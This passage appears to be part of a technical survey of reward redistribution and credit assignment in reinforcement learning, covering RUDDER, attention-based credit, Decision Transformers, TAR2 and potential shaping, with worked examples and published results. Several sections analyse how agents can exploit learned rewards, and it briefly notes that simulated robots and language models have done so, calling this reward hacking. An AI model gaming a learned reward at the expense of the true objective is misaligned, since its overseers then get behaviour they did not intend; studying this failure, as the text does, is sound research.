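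Another limitation is the sign of the credit. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide a language model's reward among its tokens according to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. They point out that because these weights are positive, the good and bad parts of an answer all get credit of the same sign. In the running example, dividing the return of 9 this way gives the key at most 9 and the button at least 0, so it cannot produce the correct credits of 10 and −1, however well the network has learned the task.

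Chan and colleagues compared their method with leaving the reward at the end and with spreading it evenly. The average rewards during training were:

| Task | Attention | Even spread | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

On the dialogue task, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered. The film review results are better evidence that the attention weights carry useful information, because spreading the reward evenly did worse there than leaving it at the end. When Chan and colleagues took the weights from the model that writes the reviews instead of from the reward model, most of the advantage of using attention weights disappeared.

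Ielanskyi and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They distinguish attribution, which concerns what led a model to produce a text, from credit assignment, which concerns what led to the reward. In their experiments on reasoning texts, two attribution methods agreed closely. One removes each part in turn, and the other measures the output's sensitivity to each part. Their own redistribution, which uses the reference solution, instead resembled value estimates from sampling many continuations of the text. They only speculate that attention weights belong with the attribution methods, but the weak result for the writing model's attention fits that view.

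*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses attention to combine information across agents and time steps, but a small separate network computes the rewards, so the credit is not tied to the attention weights. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this design and converts the predicted rewards into positive fractions of the episode's total, so all the rewards in an episode must again have the same sign.

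The later method also gives the model the final observation and action when it computes each step's reward, to link actions to the outcome. This supplies the record that RUDDER's difference inputs are meant to remove. If the final observation reveals the return, a model could fit every episode perfectly by assigning each step an equal share of the return, so a good fit would not show that it had found the actions responsible.

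## Is luck credited as if it were skill?

In a random environment, even a perfect return predictor gives credit for luck. RUDDER's optimal redistribution pays each step the change in expected return since the previous action, q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1)). Let v(s) be the expected return from state s before the agent chooses an action there. Adding and subtracting v(s_t) splits the credit into two parts:

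[q(s_t, a_t) − v(s_t)] + [v(s_t) − q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))]

The left bracket is the action's advantage, which measures skill by comparing the chosen action with what the policy usually does in that state. The right bracket measures luck, which is how much better or worse the new state is than the average result of the previous action.

In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) describe luck as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. They show that the return of any episode equals the expected return from its starting state plus all the skill and luck terms. In a deterministic environment, the luck terms are zero. The key-and-button example has been deterministic so far, so the early predictor's credit of 4.6 for taking the key was all skill.

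### A coin that decides the return

Suppose that a fair coin lands in the middle of an episode and sets the return to 1 on heads or 0 on tails, whatever the agent does. The expected return is 0.5 before the coin lands and either 1 or 0 afterward, so the redistribution assigns a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 at that point. RUDDER gives this reward to the agent's next action, so if the agent happens to jump after the coin lands heads, the jump receives +0.5.

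The luck term averages to zero for any given previous state and action. Since the only reward comes at the end, q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1)) is the average of v(s_t) over all the states that could follow, and the luck term is the difference between v(s_t) and that average.

The luck term also doesn't contain the new action a_t, so it raises or lowers the credit of every action in a state by the same amount. After heads, jumping and standing still both earn 0.5, and the comparison between them is correct.

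This last argument does not always hold, because an action's average credit also depends on what usually came before it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that accurate predictions lead to correct credit for a policy that depends only on the current state, so their proof does not cover episodes pooled from several policies. Suppose that experts open a door worth 10 in 90% of their attempts and beginners in 10%, because their techniques differ. Afterward, experts always whistle and beginners always hum, which affects nothing. When the door opens, the luck term is 10 − 9 = 1 for an expert and 10 − 1 = 9 for a beginner. When it stays shut, the terms are −9 and −1. Humming therefore gets 8 more credit than whistling whether or not the door opens.

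With the pooled data described earlier, useless habits of experts gained credit, but here a useless habit of beginners gains it because beginners' successes are more surprising. The problem disappears if the state includes the technique the player used. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) likewise notes that the state may need to include the whole history when the data come from a mixture of policies.

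Redistribution still handles luck better than Monte Carlo methods. Arjona-Medina and colleagues calculate that, with Monte Carlo methods, the number of earlier estimates disturbed by one random event can at first grow exponentially with the number of steps before it. With redistribution, the event disturbs only one step, as long as the agent judges actions by their immediate reward. If the predictor's inputs never include the coin's result, the prediction stays at 0.5 and the compensation term adds the remaining ±0.5 at the end.

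### Is it noise or a wrong attribution?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat the shift as harmless, and even as useful because subtracting the previous step's value reduces variance the way a baseline does. A baseline is a reference value that many learning algorithms subtract from the return before judging an action. In their view, credit for luck is noise that disappears with enough data.

But the coin would have landed heads without the jump, so by a counterfactual standard the jump's 0.5 is spurious credit. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) accept both points in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the credit from standard policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when the return is high, as correct on average but highly variable. They also give an example in which it is wrong. Alice plays soccer badly with strangers, but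 her partner Megan is excellent and wins them the game. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and their chance of winning was even beforehand, so the algorithm reinforces everything Alice did.

Mesnard and colleagues' remedy is a baseline that uses information from after the action. Once Megan's skill is known, the expected result is close to +1, so Alice's actions get almost no credit. They prove that such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and never makes the credit more variable, provided that the added information is independent of the action. Megan's skill meets this condition. Her winning goal might not, because Alice's pass could have set it up. (Li and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values, which they test on a benchmark called SkillLuck, also aim to separate skill from luck.)

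Pignatelli and colleagues point out that this approach counts the agent's own later actions as luck too. Under RUDDER's redistribution, later actions have their own skill terms, so only the environment's randomness counts as luck.

How much harm the noise does depends on what the agent can tell apart. Suppose that after the coin lands, the agent can press a button that lowers the return by 0.1. If it presses half the time, the credits after heads are 0.45 for pressing and 0.55 for not pressing. An agent that keeps separate estimates for heads and tails needs only one try of each action after heads to see that pressing is worse. If its estimates lump heads and tails together, the luck of the coin can hide the button's cost:

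| Tries of each action | Chance that pressing looks better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001% |

Real agents usually fall between these two cases. A neural network can learn that states like "heads" come with extra reward and subtract that reward. RUDDER's Atari agent includes a value network for the redistributed reward that can do this. Until the network has learned to do so, the agent reinforces whatever it happened to do after a lucky event.

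Pan and Schölkopf measured the effect of ignoring luck in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. They trained one agent that estimated both skill and luck and another that assumed the luck was zero. In the deterministic games, the two scored about the same. In the games with random events, the agent that ignored luck scored lower. This shows that luck can matter in practice, but the agents did not use redistributed rewards, and they learned from data collected by older policies, where ignoring luck can bias the estimates as well as make them noisier. Estimating luck also requires a model of how likely each next state is, and Pan and Schölkopf trained a separate network for this.

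### When the outcome decides which episodes count

Luck averages out only if lucky and unlucky episodes appear in the data as often as they really occur. Suppose the agent can choose whether to bet on the coin, and the predictor trains only on episodes with a return of 1. It then predicts 1 as soon as the agent bets. Landing heads gets no credit, and the bet gets credit for the whole win. More data selected in the same way would not correct this.

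RUDDER's Atari version selects its predictor's training data partly by outcome. The predictor trains only on a "lessons buffer" of up to 128 stretches of play. When the buffer is full, a new stretch enters only if it ranks above the lowest-ranked one. The ranking gives equal weight to the size of the predictor's error and to how far the return is from the buffer's average. The predictor also trains more often on stretches with larger errors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect the largest changes in expected return to occur more often in episodes with very high or very low returns, which is a reason to favor such episodes.

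The following example is our own reasoning from these rules, not a measured result. Suppose the agent can either take the key, for a guaranteed return of 10, or try a lottery door. The door gives 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its average return is 5.

If the buffer ranks episodes only by how far their return is from the buffer's average return, it ends up with about half wins and half losses. While wins are in the minority, the average is below 50, so wins are further from it and replace other episodes. If wins become the majority, losses replace them. Once the average is 50, key episodes drop out because their return of 10 is closer to it than a loss's 0 or a win's 100. Ranking by prediction error also favors wins while they are rare.

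The predictor then learns that trying the lottery door is worth 50 instead of 5. If its prediction for the key stays at 10 from earlier training, the credits are:

| Event | Correct credit | Credit after selection |
|---|---|---|
| choosing the lottery door instead of the key | −5 | +40 |
| finding the prize | +95 | +50 |
| finding nothing | −5 | −50 |

In actual play, the agent finds nothing 95% of the time, so the average credit after opening the door is −45 instead of 0. The credit over the whole sequence still adds up to −5, as return equivalence requires, but an agent that judges the choice by its immediate reward would pick the lottery door every time. RUDDER's quality check would not detect this, just as it does not detect late prediction, because the final prediction is correct.

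Several things could make the effect smaller in practice. Favoring extreme returns does no harm when luck is symmetric, as with the fair coin, because the buffer keeps heads and tails equally often. The Atari agent doesn't learn from the buffer, and it takes later rewards into account, so the −45 would offset much of the mistake. RUDDER used no lessons buffer in its three main artificial tasks, so this selection cannot have affected those results. For Atari, one could test for the effect directly by training the same predictor on randomly chosen episodes and comparing the credit it gives just before random events.

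### Agents that aim for a high return

Selection by outcome has caused clear failures in the Decision Transformer (2021), a related method that does not redistribute rewards. The model learns from recorded episodes which action usually comes next, given the situation and the return that followed. A user then specifies a high return, and the model chooses the actions that went with that return in the recordings.

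In the lottery example, every episode with a return of 100 went through the lottery door. A model asked for 100 therefore always tries that door and averages 5, although the key would have given it 10. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) identified this problem and tested it with a similar gamble, in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Even a model that learned the recorded frequencies perfectly would gamble a third of the time when asked for a return of 1, and would average −0.17.

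Experiments confirmed the failure. On the gambling task, where the highest possible average is 1, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won about 57% of games, and increasing the training data from 5% of the recordings to all five million frames did not help. A standard method that estimates the average value of each action scored 1.0 on the gambling task and won about 70% of games in 2048.

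Paster and colleagues also prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome would not change the probabilities of the environment's random events. A return of 100 does not meet this condition, because it implies that the prize was there. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes by the agent's behavior so that the groups reveal nothing about luck, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the lottery example, the groups would be the two choices, with averages of 10 and 5, so a model asked for 10 would take the key. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.81 on 2048. It needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the grouping turns out.

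*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high return in a random environment favors actions with a chance of exceptional results over actions with a high average return.

Russo shows that imitating successful episodes cannot make a policy worse if success is the actual goal and the imitation is exact. The main weakness of this method is that the improvement may be tiny. For example, when two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the old policy chooses them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

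Returns that are not simply success or failure need a rule for what counts as success. Russo's safe rule labels each episode a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the lottery example, the probability could be 100% for the prize, 10% for the key and 0% for finding nothing. Key episodes then count as successes 10% of the time and lottery episodes 5%. An agent that had chosen each half the time would then take the key two-thirds of the time, raising its average return from 7.5 to 8.3. If only returns above 50 counted as successes, the agent would always try the lottery door and its average would fall to 5.

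A threshold can also help. In another of Russo's examples, 99 options give widely varying results that average 0.5, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds improved the policy more than the safe rule did, because the reliable option passed them more often than the others. At still higher thresholds, the volatile options passed more often than the reliable one, and the policy became worse than before.

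## Can an agent gain redistributed reward while losing true return?

An agent can gain redistributed reward while losing true return if an episode's redistributed rewards don't add up to its true return, or if the agent gives later rewards too little weight. Otherwise, misplaced credit does not change which behavior is best. In the lottery example, an agent that adds up rewards over the whole episode would still prefer the key, despite the inflated credit for choosing the lottery door.

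### Why exact sums keep the same policies optimal

Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that such tasks have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The proof doesn't depend on which steps receive the reward, so it holds however badly the credit is placed.

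The compensation term makes the sums match in every single episode. Take the model that sees only the button and predicts 1 + 7B. It pays 1 at the start and 7 for a press, so the compensation at the end is

(10K − B) − (1 + 7B) = 10K − 8B − 1

| Key | Button | Credit from the model | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken | pressed | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| taken | not pressed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| not taken | pressed | 8 | −9 | −1 |
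| not taken | not pressed | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The term −8B cancels the 7 credited to the button and subtracts its true penalty of 1. The term 10K adds the reward for the key, to which the model assigned no credit. Over the whole episode, pressing the button still lowers the return by 1 and taking the key still raises it by 10.

The model learned to assign credit from one policy's behavior, but the redistributed rewards sum to the true return for any behavior, including behavior that no earlier policy showed. The agent therefore cannot gain redistributed reward while losing true return, even if its policy changes. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also holds when the agent sees only part of the state. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to teams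 of agents, but assumes that the redistributed rewards sum to the team's return. A trained model without compensation meets that assumption only approximately.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the totals need not be equal, as long as an increasing function turns every policy's expected return in one task into its expected return in the other. Applying such a function to each episode's return instead can change how policies rank. Squaring the returns in the lottery example gives the key 100 and the lottery door an average of 500, so the worse choice looks better. Replacing each return by its sign, +1 or −1, removes the button's penalty for an agent with the key, because 9 and 10 both become 1.

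### When later rewards count for less

The proof for redistribution assumes that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Many agents instead use a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ^k. With a discount of 0.9 and the compensation ten steps after the press, pressing the button is worth

7 − 8 × 0.9^10 = 7 − 8 × 0.349 = +4.2

With the original delayed reward, it would be worth −0.35. Redistribution turns this small loss into a large gain, even though the redistributed rewards add up to exactly the right undiscounted total.

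With a discount closer to 1, the problem still occurs, but only at longer delays. With 0.99, pressing becomes profitable when the compensation comes at least 14 steps later, and with 0.999 when it comes at least 134 steps later. Episodes in games and robot simulations often last hundreds or thousands of steps.

Wang and colleagues correct for discounting by dividing a reward by γ^k when moving it k steps later. Taking back the button's 7 after ten steps would therefore mean subtracting 7/0.349, or about 20. After 100 steps, it would mean subtracting more than 260,000. A correction that large is hard to learn from, and it would greatly magnify small errors in the model's credit.

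Some ways of using redistributed rewards have the same effect as discounting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe one variant, which they note assumes an optimal redistribution, where an action's score is its own reward plus λ times the next step's score, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, pressing again scores +4.2. Judging actions only by their immediate reward is the same as setting λ = 0, which gives pressing the full +7.

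Redistribution speeds up learning because the agent can give less weight to distant rewards, but the compensation corrects a mistake only if the agent takes those rewards into account. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that even non-optimal redistributions ensure correct learning, since the optimal policies stay the same. That is true for an agent that estimates whole returns without discounting, but not for one that gives distant rewards less weight.

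The position of the compensation also matters, even without discounting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread it evenly over all steps in some experiments. In the ten-step version of the example, the agent presses the button at step 5, so steps 5 to 10 carry six-tenths of the −8, or −4.8, and steps 1 to 4 carry the other −3.2. Most algorithms score an action only by the rewards from that step on, because an action normally can't affect earlier rewards. They would leave out the −3.2 and score the press at 7 − 4.8 = +2.2, although the total for the episode is correct.

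Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if each expected reward depends only on what has happened up to that step. Compensation at the end meets this condition. The rewards from any step on then equal the return minus the credit already given, and the next action can't change that credit. The comparison between two actions is therefore the same, on average, as with the original reward. Wrong credit changes how noisy the comparison is but doesn't bias it. Evenly spread compensation breaks the condition because a later press changes the rewards of earlier steps.

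### Missing information and cut episodes

An agent that learns by temporal differences relies on its estimate for the next state instead of waiting for the compensation. If its inputs no longer show that it pressed the button, that estimate is the same whether or not it did. The agent then credits the press with the 7 but never with the −8. With the original reward, the same agent would only have missed the button's penalty of 1.

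Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat the compensation's dependence on earlier steps as a random effect. In this example, however, that dependence corrects the mistake. An agent would learn the correction if its inputs recorded the press, or if it added up the actual rewards to the end of the episode.

Another difficulty arises when training begins before the episode is over. RUDDER's Atari version works with pieces of 512 steps and treats the start of each as the start of a new episode. If the game continues beyond a piece, the agent's value network estimates the reward still to come. A compensation computed at the end of that piece can only match that estimate, because the true return is not yet known.

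Suppose the cut falls between the button and the end of the episode, and the value network has learned the same confounded pattern as the predictor. It predicts a return of 8 after a press and 1 otherwise. The predictor's credit then matches the estimated return, so the compensation is zero and the button keeps its credit of 7. The value network will improve if the agent often presses the button without the key, but until then both networks share the same error and the compensation doesn't correct it.

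### Training on the model's credit alone

Methods that fit step rewards directly, such as randomized return decomposition, usually train the agent on the fitted rewards without compensation. Under the model 1 + 7B, an agent that presses the button and skips the key then receives a redistributed reward of 8, while its true return is −1. The model assigns no reward to the key, so the agent will skip it if reaching it is even slightly inconvenient.

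An agent can also do things that never occurred in the training episodes. If the model assigns 7 to pressing the button in a given state, and pressing leaves the state unchanged, the agent can collect the 7 repeatedly. Five presses without the key would earn 36 in redistributed reward but a true return of −5. Computing credit as the difference between successive predictions limits this particular exploit, because the credits add up to the last prediction, so a second press earns credit only if it raises the prediction further.

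The problem can occur even when the model fits the training data perfectly. If the agent always does both acts or neither in that data, credits of 0 for the key and 9 for the button fit every return exactly. The agent could then skip the key and still earn 9 from the model, while its true return is −1. Simulated robots and language models have also exploited learned rewards in practice.

Retraining on the agent's new behavior can correct the model. Suppose the agent adds 100 episodes with only the button to the original 100, and the model again fits the pooled returns from B alone. The average return after a press drops from 8 to 2, so the button's credit falls from 7 to 1. After another 100 such episodes, the credit is −0.2. By then, the agent has run 200 episodes that each returned 11 less than the best policy would have. If the true outcome is expensive or dangerous, finding the error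 this way may be unacceptable.

### A bound on the loss

The largest error in a model's summed credit limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimizing that credit. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be the expected sum of its credits, both without discounting. If the summed credit is within e of the return in every possible episode, then J(π) and Ĵ(π) differ by at most e for every policy, because an average of errors can't be larger than the largest error.

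Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest summed credit. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + e ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e ≤ J(π̂) + 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no policy has a higher summed credit than π̂. π̂ therefore loses at most 2e in true return. An agent whose summed credit is within d of the highest possible loses at most 2e + d. With exact compensation, e is zero, and the bound reduces to the return equivalence result.

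No smaller bound holds in general. If two choices have true returns of 10 and 8 and the model predicts 9 for both, the error e is 1, and the agent may pick the worse choice and lose 2.

For the model 1 + 7B, the errors are 1 when the agent does both acts or neither, and 9 when it does only one. So e is 9 and the bound is 18. The actual loss can reach 11, when the agent gets −1 instead of 10.

The average training error can't replace e. Of the hundred recorded episodes, ninety have an absolute error of 1 and ten have an absolute error of 9, so the average is 1.8. Doubling that would suggest a maximum loss of 3.6, about a third of the actual loss. The average is low because the old policy rarely took only the key, which is what the agent should learn to do, or pressed only the button, which is what it may actually choose.

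An average error does give a bound if the old policy could produce every episode that the new one can. If the new policy makes no episode more than C times as likely as before, its average absolute error is at most C times the old average. For the button-only policy, C is 20, because those episodes made up 5% of the data. C can be huge in long episodes. If the new policy always makes a choice that the old policy made 90% of the time, a sequence of 100 such choices becomes about 38,000 times as likely, so even a tiny average error on the old data allows a large error on that sequence. If the new policy can produce a sequence that the old policy never does, there is no finite C.

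For the same reason, testing the model on held-out episodes gives limited reassurance. If they come from the same policy as the training episodes, the rare cases are just as rare in them. Episodes from the agent's new policy would be a better test, but the bound also needs small errors on the truly optimal policy, which the agent may never have tried.

### What the agent learns with correct totals

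Return equivalence preserves which policy is best, but a learning algorithm may still settle on a worse one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove for RUDDER because "locally stable attractors may not correspond to optimal policies." An attractor here is a combination of predictor and policy that further training does not change.

Suppose that, in the key and button example, an agent always does both and its model credits each act with 4.5, half the return of 9. If the agent judges acts by their immediate credit, it has a reason to keep doing both. New episodes then look like the old ones, so the model still fits them perfectly and the compensation is always zero. The agent keeps getting a return of 9 and never discovers the policy that gets 10. Occasional episodes with the key alone would reveal the mistake, as described earlier.

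Even without misleading credit, two return-equivalent tasks can differ in how hard they are to learn. Wang and colleagues moved rewards to later steps and corrected them for the discount, so that the optimal policy stayed the same. In a simple task where the agent had to identify the interval containing a random number, performance after a million training steps fell as the delay grew. In a version of the pole-balancing task CartPole, performance did not decline steadily. They suggest that this kind of continuous control is naturally robust to delay.

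### RUDDER's safeguard for Atari games

In the Atari version, the agent receives redistributed rewards before the game is over. The quality check described earlier limits the damage if the predictor is wrong. The agent keeps two value estimates, one for the original reward and one for the redistributed reward. From each it computes an advantage, a_o and a_r, and then trains on

a = (1 − quality) × a_o + quality × a_r

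The quality is 1 if the final prediction is exactly right and falls to 0 when the error reaches a fifth of the largest return seen so far. This is the earlier formula in the game's own units. The same weight applies when training the value estimate for redistributed reward, so a poor predictor has little influence there too.

This safeguard works well on the running example if the largest return so far is 10. The weight is then 0.5 when the agent does both acts or neither, because the error is 1, and 0 when the agent does only one, because the error is 9. An agent that drops the key and presses the button therefore gets only the original reward.

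It also matters how the mixture ranks pressing against not pressing. For an agent with the recorded habits and accurate value estimates that take the key into account, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Reward used | Advantage of pressing over not pressing |
|---|---|
| original only | −1 |
| redistributed only | +7 |
| quality weighting, largest return 10 | −0.6 |
| quality weighting, largest return 100 | +3.7 |

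The last row changes only one thing: the agent has once found a treasure worth 100. The safeguard now tolerates errors of up to 20, so an error of 9 leaves the redistributed reward with a weight of 0.55. The sign changes when the largest return passes about 47. A single exceptional score can thus disable the safeguard for everything worth much less, and the scale never shrinks.

Randomness causes the opposite problem. Suppose chance raises or lowers a return of 10 by 3 in a way that the predictor can't see. The largest return is then 13, and the best possible prediction has an error of 3. That is more than a fifth of 13, so the redistributed reward gets no weight. When discussing the compensation, Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the predictor's errors from random rewards early in learning.

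*Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) reports this difficulty in practice. In its comparison with RUDDER on a key-and-door task, noise in the returns made the quality estimate too unreliable to use, so the experimenters mixed the two advantages in a fixed proportion. Equal weights worked best of the settings they tried. They caution that leaving out parts of RUDDER may have hurt its performance.

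A fixed proportion stays the same when the agent starts to exploit an error. With equal weights, pressing the button in the running example would have an advantage of 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 1 = +3. The redistributed reward would need a weight below one-eighth for pressing to have a negative advantage. The best setting in the same comparison also had a discount of 0.92. With that discount, pressing would still be worth about +3.5 even if the redistributed reward compensated exactly for the error ten steps later.

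### Potential-based redistribution

Potential shaping offers protection that works with discounting. It keeps the original reward and adds, at each step from state s to state s′,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions sum to γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), because everything in between cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, what remains depends only on where the episode started, which the agent can't influence.

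For example, suppose every state in which the agent has pressed the button has a potential of 7, and the potential returns to zero when the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the press adds 6.3 to the reward. Each later step subtracts 0.7, except the last, which subtracts 7. Discounted back to the press, these penalties add up to exactly 6.3, so the agent gains nothing from pressing the button even if the model is completely wrong about it. The penalty is also mostly spread over many small amounts, instead of being one enormous amount at the end.

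The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. If the potential is still 7 when the episode ends, the agent keeps part of the credit, or all of it if rewards are not discounted. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that adding a separate final state with a potential of zero always meets the condition.

They also show that potential shaping is a special case of return-equivalent redistribution, but argue that it gives up much of the speed. The original reward still arrives late, so the agent still has to connect it to early actions. They built a task to demonstrate this, in which only the first two of 20 moves matter and the correct second move costs 50 immediately but earns 150 at the end. The average numbers of episodes needed to learn it were:

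| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| RUDDER | 1,049 |
| look-back advice, best version | 35,852 |
| potential shaping, best version | 170,455 |
| Q(λ), without shaping | 186,874 |

Look-back advice is a shaping variant whose potential depends on actions as well as states. All the shaping methods took their potentials from the reward redistribution, so they used similar information. The task was designed to be hard for shaping, and the gap may be smaller on other tasks. Still, the result shows that protecting against misattributed credit can remove most of the benefit of correct credit.

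### Does TAR2 preserve the optimal policies?

TAR2 is a method for teams of agents that claims the protection of potential shaping without restricting the model in the same way. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation*, introduced the claim, and Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, give a proof. Their model assigns a weight to each time step and, within each step, a weight to each agent. Both sets of weights are positive and add up to 1. Agent i's redistributed reward at step t is

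r_(i,t) = (agent weight) × (time weight) × R

where R is the team's return for the episode. The new reward is this amount plus the original reward. If the claim were correct, the optimal policies would be safe however badly the model chose the weights.

In their proof, Kapoor and colleagues define an agent's potential at step t as the episode's return R times the sum of that agent's combined weights up to t. The redistributed reward is then the difference between successive potentials, and they conclude that the shaping theorem applies. But the theorem they cite requires the potential to be a function of the state. Their potential depends on R, which includes what happens after step t, so the same state can have different potentials in different episodes.

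This gap is serious because any sequence of rewards can be written as the differences between successive values of its running total. If a running total counted as a potential, giving an agent a reward of 7 for every press of the button would also be potential shaping, and no added reward could change the optimal policy. The condition at the end of the episode also fails, because an agent's potential ends at its share of the return, which depends on what the agent did.

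The conclusion is still correct for a single agent without discounting. Because the weights add up to 1, the redistributed rewards sum to R however accurate the model is. Adding the original reward makes the total 2R, so the same policies are optimal. But the weights also depend on the final observation, so a later action can change the reward of an earlier step. An algorithm that counts only the rewards from each step on can then misestimate an action's value even though the total is right, as with evenly spread compensation.

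With several agents, each trained on its own reward, the conclusion can fail. Suppose one agent decides about the key and another about the button, and the model gives the second agent 50% of the return if it presses and 10% if it doesn't. When the first agent takes the key, the second faces these rewards:

| Button | Team return | Own share | Team return plus own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| pressed | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
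| not pressed | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The second agent gets more reward by pressing, with or without the original reward, although pressing lowers the team's return by 1. The team's best policy is no longer stable, because the second agent gains by departing from it.

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that redistribution keeps the direction of each agent's policy updates and changes only their size. They correctly show that an agent's total redistributed reward is δ × R, where δ is the agent's share, between 0 and 1. But they then treat δ as fixed, although it varies between episodes and depends on the agent's actions. Multiplying returns by different positive numbers keeps their signs but can change which return is larger. In the table, 10 is more than 9, but 10% of 10 is less than 50% of 9.

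The claim would hold if every agent always received the same fixed share. All agents would then have the same objective as the team, but the method would no longer distinguish between their contributions. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, uses a simple example to show that individual and shared redistributed rewards can encourage different policies. In discussing one of their comparison methods, Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that rewarding agents only for their individual contributions can make them greedy and discourage teamwork.

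Their experiments support making the weights add up to 1, since removing this constraint made learning unstable and led to worse policies. This suggests that keeping the redistributed total equal to the return is useful even though the potential-based proof fails. The experiments did not include an agent that could raise its own share at the team's expense, so they don't test whether redistribution preserves the team's optimal policy.

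## What have experiments in games and simulated robots shown?

Experiments have shown that redistribution can put reward on the wrong steps and that agents sometimes learn more slowly with it than without it. They have not clearly shown an agent gaining redistributed reward while losing true return. The clear cases of that come from a related field, in which a model learns rewards from comparisons between episodes.

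### Three grades of evidence

Wrong credit, slower learning and exploitation are different findings, and each needs its own measurement:

| Finding | What experimenters must compare | Example with the model 1 + 7B |
|---|---|---|
| wrong credit | a step's credit and its true effect on the return | pressing the button gets 7, but its true effect is −1 |
| slower learning | the true returns of agents trained with and without the method | the agent needs more episodes before it reliably takes the key |
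| exploitation | the learned reward and the true return of a worse and a better policy | pressing the button alone earns 8 and taking the key alone earns 1, but the true returns are −1 and 10 |

A low true return can mean that the agent exploited the learned reward or that it learned very little. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, distinguishes these cases. If a bad output gets a higher learned reward than the best output, maximizing the learned reward can lead to exploitation, which the study calls reward hacking. If the bad output's learned reward is below the best output's but above the current policy's average, training can stall near the bad output.

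The credits computed earlier for randomized return decomposition, with five of ten steps sampled, could cause such a stall. They were 3.84 for the key and 2.13 for the button. An agent that starts out doing neither would gain credit by pressing the button alone, although it would gain more by taking the key alone. It might therefore press the button for a long time before it learns to take the key. Until then, its true return would be as low as that of an agent exploiting the model 1 + 7B, so someone who measured only true returns could not tell the two agents apart.

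### RUDDER on 52 Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues published the earliest direct evidence. They trained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Each game had three runs of 200 million frames, with settings tuned for PPO alone. Over the last ten games of training, the average score was higher with RUDDER in 29 games and lower in 23. (In two of the 23, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the printed scores are equal.)

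The 29-to-23 split by itself is weak evidence that redistribution helps, because a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if each game were a coin toss. The results are much better in the four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because high scores depend on delayed rewards. RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest.

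Some of the losses were large too:

| Game | PPO alone | With RUDDER | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | spurious redistributed rewards |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | overfitting to the first levels |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | explaining away |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | slow learning |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 | none |
| Asteroids | 310,505 | 154,479 | none |

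The paper gives these explanations in a single sentence and attributes most of the failures to the LSTM. In Hero, the average score over all of training also fell by almost half, from 22,746 to 12,162. This happened even though RUDDER's quality check was supposed to reduce a poor predictor's influence.

If a large reward is assigned to a moment when nothing relevant seems to happen, it is reasonable to suspect that the credit is spurious. But a player can't always see which moments matter, since a small step sideways may avoid an enemy several seconds later. A better test is to restore the game at that moment in an emulator, choose another action and let the same policy continue many times. If the average score doesn't change, the original action did not deserve the credit.

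Even when spurious credit is confirmed, it may not be the cause of a low score. The same errors might be just as common in Bowling, where RUDDER did well, and studying only the failures would not reveal them. One could test the explanation for Hero by removing the suspicious rewards, retraining the agent and checking whether its score recovers, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues do not report such an experiment. Their results therefore show that the agent learned worse in Hero and that wrong credit is a plausible cause.

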